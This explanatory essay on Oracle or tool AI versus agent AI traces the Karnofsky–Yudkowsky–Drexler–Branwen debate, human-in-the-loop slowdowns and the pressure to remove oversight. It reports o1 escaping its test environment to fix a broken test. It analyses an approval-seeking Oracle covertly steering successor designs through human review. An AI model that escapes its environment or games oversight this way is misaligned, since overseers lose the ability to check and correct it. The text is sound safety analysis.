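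Later events support Karnofsky on one point and Tallinn on another. The first widely used general AI systems were chat models, which answered questions and did not come from a program rewriting itself. That is close to what Karnofsky expected. But OpenAI and Anthropic made AI research one of the main uses of their models rather than leaving it until last. Tallinn had predicted this when he called self-improvement the "lowest hanging fruit" for a developer who was not worried about safety.

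### Tool AI and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky returned to the idea in a long public critique of the Singularity Institute in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. He calls a program a tool if it works out which action would best achieve a goal and then explains its calculation to the user. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. Programmers can choose which of these final steps to write.

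He thought earlier papers had described Oracles as agents that people either lock in a box or give the goal of answering questions. A tool would have no goals, so it might misunderstand a question but would have no reason to deceive anyone. Tools still count as Oracles in the broad sense, because they affect the world only through their answers.

Karnofsky also denied that self-improvement would turn a tool into an agent. He argued that a tool could improve for a set number of rounds, or until it reached a chosen level of intelligence, and the result would be a better tool. He may be right, but a rapid series of such rounds would be an intelligence explosion even if every system in it was a tool.

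Yudkowsky replied later that year. He accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but he thought a short English description made it sound much easier to build than it would be. For one thing, no program can check every possible sequence of actions. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would take about 3,000 years. A real planner, including Google Maps, can examine only some of the possibilities, and its answer depends partly on how it selects them.

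His example of a hard planning problem was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. They could not have done this with innate planning ability alone, so they studied the puzzle's structure, invented new methods and wrote new programs. A tool that outdid them at this sort of problem would also have to do original research and write its own programs, even if it never changed itself.

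Explaining an answer may be just as hard as finding it. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason was a search through billions of possible sequences. If programmers require explanations that people can understand, the tool has to predict what its readers will believe and choose its words to fit. One commenter imagined a patient who asks a program how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program replies that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

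This happens because the program counts the effect of its own words as part of the solution. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that designers could avoid this. He said an AI can rate each option by what would happen if people adopted it, without rating its advice by how likely they are to adopt it. In the patient's case, one program would compare treatments and another would describe the best of them. Drexler admitted that competition might still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

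### Whether an Oracle needs goals

Karnofsky's claim that a tool wants nothing contradicts an argument Yudkowsky had made four years earlier. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI that answers difficult questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He argued that it has to plan what to learn, choose good ways of solving problems and pick one answer from an enormous number of possible answers.

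People overlook this, he thought, because answering a question feels effortless. Even someone who says that it is half past seven has pursued goals to get that answer. She earned the money to buy a watch, learned as a baby to turn her head, and looked at the watch. An AI under strong pressure to produce good answers may find ways of doing so that its makers never wanted. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, it fills the universe with tiny users who ask very easy questions.

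Whether Yudkowsky's argument applies depends on the kind of question. A calculator multiplies 347 by 29 in a fixed series of steps, without any choice about how to think. A simple trained translation program also runs each sentence through a fixed calculation. Its training needed an aim, which was to make the translations more accurate, but the finished program doesn't have to pursue that aim. Drexler points out that AI systems, unlike people, can perform without learning, so a released version can stay the same however often people use it.

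A chess program does search, and it's reasonable to say that its goal is to win. But it can only consider legal moves. A faster computer would help it win more often, yet it will never try to get one, because buying a computer isn't a move in chess. Making the search more powerful improves the program's chess without giving it new kinds of action.

"How can we train a better AI?" is a different kind of question, because nobody can list the possible moves. The Oracle has to decide which ideas are promising, write programs to test them and judge when to give up. More data and computing power would help with almost any question like this, and if the Oracle can run code on a machine with an internet connection, it could try to get more of both. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for such questions, and an intelligence explosion depends on them.

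But an Oracle could prefer some lines of thought to others without preferring some states of the world to others. It could search for a new training method on a single isolated computer, stop after a week and report failure if it had found nothing. It would not need to want a bigger computer in order to recognise a promising idea. It is hard, though, to make sure that training has produced only preferences about lines of thought. Tests can't easily show this, just as the CoinRun scores could not show whether the AI was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

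Telling the Oracle to affect the world only through its answers wouldn't help. Yudkowsky notes that even a spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, so no physical machine could obey. The makers would have to say which effects count, and a very intelligent system might find one they hadn't thought of.

The search could also run outside the AI, as in AlphaEvolve, where the language model only suggests edits and an ordinary program directs the search. The system as a whole pursues a goal, but the part that answers questions may not have one. Yudkowsky was right that something has to direct a difficult search, but a program outside the Oracle can do that.

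### A loop with people in it

Suppose that researchers solve these problems and build an Oracle that has no goals, never touches the internet and tells the truth as far as it knows. They could still use it to start a loop:

1. They ask how to build an AI that is better at AI research.
2. Engineers carry out the answer and train a new Oracle.
3. They test it and keep it if it is better than the old one.
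4. They put the same question to the new Oracle.

Restricting an AI to answering questions doesn't change how good its ideas are. The loop is still recursive self-improvement even though the Oracle never acts and doesn't need to know that the loop exists, and progress speeds up if k is above 1.

Drexler's account of automated research explains why the loop does not need an agent. He looked at the work that goes into improving AI, rather than imagining a single machine that transforms itself, as people usually had. This work includes inventing training methods, writing tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires an AI that can do everything. If separate systems can do each task, together they can improve AI technology, including the next versions of themselves.

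In Drexler's view, self-transforming agents "play no natural role" in this process. An AI industry might produce them but would not need them to make progress. He thought that combining all these abilities in one independent agent would make the job harder without improving the result. He also warned that people had become complacent because they assumed an explosion could not start without such an agent. Automated research was already speeding up in 2019, and he saw no obvious limit to how fast it could become.

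Some of the systems in Drexler's account are not Oracles, however. An automatic search can design thousands of networks, train each one and keep the best without anyone reading the designs first. Each part may have only a narrow task, but the combined system runs code in pursuit of a goal, which makes it an agent. Drexler therefore shows that an explosion doesn't need one general-purpose agent with plans of its own, but not that it would be just as fast if people had to carry out every answer themselves.

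### How much people slow the loop

Suppose one round takes ten weeks. The AI and its computers need five of them, and people need the other five to read the answer, write the code and check the result. If the AI's part became instant, a round would still take five weeks, so even a perfect Oracle could at most double the pace.

In general, if people account for a share h of each round and everything else becomes s times as fast, the number of rounds per year is multiplied by

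1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how much faster the rounds become.

| People's share of each round at the start | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The law limits how often the rounds happen but not how much each one achieves. If an AI becomes 10% better at research in each of ten rounds a year, it ends the year about 2.6 times as good. If it becomes twice as good each round, it ends the year about 1,000 times as good. The delay between rounds slows the growth without stopping it, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile.

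The delay would prevent the most extreme kind of explosion, in which the time AI software takes to double keeps shrinking without limit. If people need at least a month for each doubling, the pace in the returns model levels off at one doubling a month after about 15 months. The software would still improve about 4,000-fold over the following year, provided that improvements did not run out. But people would have a month between doublings to notice that something was wrong and stop.

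An answer-only AI would protect people less if they began to approve its answers without studying them. An engineer who gets a 2,000-line program from an AI that has been right 50 times may only skim it. She could also save time by asking for a year's research plan instead of one experiment, since a single approval then covers much more work. In both cases, she still makes the decision, but she knows less about what she is approving.

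Drexler suggests another way to reduce the delay. He argues that people can guide and monitor research without taking part in its main loop. They could set the aims, watch the results and intervene when necessary while automated research continued. This would be much faster and preserve some human control, but it would give up the rule that nothing happens until a person acts on an answer.

### How answerers become agents

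The faster an AI becomes, the more its owners gain by removing people from the loop. At first, the AI's part of a round might take 36 weeks and the people's part four, so removing the people would save only 10% of the time. Once the AI's part takes one week, removing the same four weeks of human work would save 80% of the time and make rounds five times as fast.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology and statistics, based an economic argument on this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay uses the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the decision time, speeding up the software can never make the firm more than twice as fast, and its rivals will beat it to every trade. Users also tend to want the job done more than they want advice. For example, someone who asks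 for directions usually wants to be at the destination and would be happy not to drive.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, each player has a computer to help. At first, strong players chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose between moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. If a person can't judge an answer better than the AI can, having them review it delays the process without making it safer.

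Branwen also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. DeepMind's AlphaGo became about as good as a professional Go player by learning to predict the moves in human games. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that had never come up in the human games. An agent can also choose just to answer, as a tool does, so with enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, it should never do worse than a tool.

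The example of AlphaGo, though, supports only the narrower conclusion that an AI may need to act while it learns, but not while people use it. AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board, and after training it could have recommended moves to a human player without losing any skill. Some of Branwen's critics add that language models got most of their ability by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which is a tool's task. The economic argument seems stronger, because it applies even if tools and agents are equally intelligent.

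Tallinn had mentioned similar pressures in 2011, when he expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of a very powerful Oracle could take over the world without turning it into an agent. A year later, Karnofsky proposed letting tools gather data with less and less human review as each step proved reliable. That is a sensible way to save time, but it also gradually turns a tool into an agent.

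Chat models went through the same change within a few months. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write replies. A programmer who wanted to use its code had to copy it into another window, run it and paste any error message back. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT search the web and run code itself. In the same month, an independent developer released Auto-GPT, which gave the language model GPT-4 a goal, carried out the steps it suggested, fed the results back and prompted it for the next step. Auto-GPT was very close to the master program that Tallinn had described.

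Auto-GPT, which turned GPT-4 into an agent, often got stuck in loops or lost track of its task, so it posed little threat. GPT-4's capability faults held it back, rather than any difficulty in turning an answerer into an agent. As models made fewer mistakes, agents built this way became useful, and by 2026 AI agents were writing most of the new code at Anthropic.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that AI developers are trying to build agents because agents make business sense and users want them. It also claims that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But o1 could already run commands, so the example is better evidence of what a model may do with tools than of what an Oracle would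 do without them.

An Oracle might even recommend the change without wanting to be free. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan its owner can carry out with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone the owner could hire, so an honest answer could be to let the AI do it. The owner can rule this out in the question, but the resulting plan will probably be slower or more expensive.

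The change is not inevitable. Branwen accepts that laws, fear of disasters and worries about hacking may slow it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay warned that anyone who built only Oracles would lose to rivals with armies of robots. Another replied that researchers who can cooperate on making AI safe can also agree to build only Oracles. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because connecting an Oracle to a program that runs its answers takes very little code. It would also be hard to say which step the agreement should forbid. RAND, an American research organisation, treats purely assistive AI and autonomous agents as opposite extremes in its economic modelling, but companies have moved from one towards the other in small steps.

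Some people who expect answer-only AIs to be turned into agents think this will be less dangerous than Yudkowsky feared. If an agent consists of a predictor and a simple program that asks it what to do next, people can read the questions and answers they exchange. Most of the agent's ability would come from the predictor, which has no goals. This is an advantage over an agent that has learned to pursue goals throughout its training. But companies increasingly train their models on long tasks that involve taking actions, which makes the two kinds of agent harder to tell apart.

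### Three faults in an Oracle

Even if people resist this pressure and keep the Oracle as it is, it may give bad answers. Some of its mistakes would slow an intelligence explosion, but others could become part of it.

Mistakes that are easy to catch do little harm. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them came with proofs in Lean, a theorem prover. If one of these proofs contains a mistake, Lean rejects the proof and the model can try again. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the manuscript, but this usually takes much less time than checking the proof. An Oracle that was wrong nine times out of ten could still be very useful for work like this.

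The other manuscripts are harder to judge. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors. If half of the 722 manuscripts lack such a proof and an expert needs a week to check each one, checking them all would take one person about seven years. More experts could share the work, but few people may understand any particular result, and a model that can write hundreds of manuscripts can produce them faster than people can read them.

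Much of the advice an Oracle could give about building AI, especially about training methods, would be just as hard to judge. If engineers adopt a bad method before they find the mistake in it, later work will depend on it. Such mistakes could bring k below 1, either because they make the next Oracle worse or because people spend so long looking for them.

A goal fault can shape an answer without making it wrong. Suppose an Oracle has learned to seek its users' approval, and its engineers ask for a design that will make the next version 20% better at research. It finds ten such designs and recommends the one that will also make its successor most eager to please. Tests confirm the 20% gain, but they would have confirmed it for the other nine designs too, so the engineers can't tell from the results why the Oracle chose this one. They then build an Oracle that is better at research but has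 a stronger version of the same fault.

If this happens in six successive rounds, the Oracle and its successors have picked one out of a million possible sequences of designs, and people have checked and approved every step. The loop doesn't slow down, because each design is an improvement. A more capable Oracle makes the first two kinds of mistake less often, but this fault becomes more effective, because the Oracle can find more designs that pass the test and can better predict their side effects.

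An Oracle that doesn't care what people do with its answers would have no reason to choose in this way. Counterfactual Oracles and Scientist AI are attempts to build one. Engineers could also ask for all ten designs and pick one at random, although the Oracle might leave some out. Asking several Oracles would make omissions easier to spot. Drexler thought people could easily disrupt any cooperation between such systems, for example by giving them different training and information. But if every company that builds them rewards its models for pleasing users, the Oracles may have the same fault and favour the same designs without cooperating.
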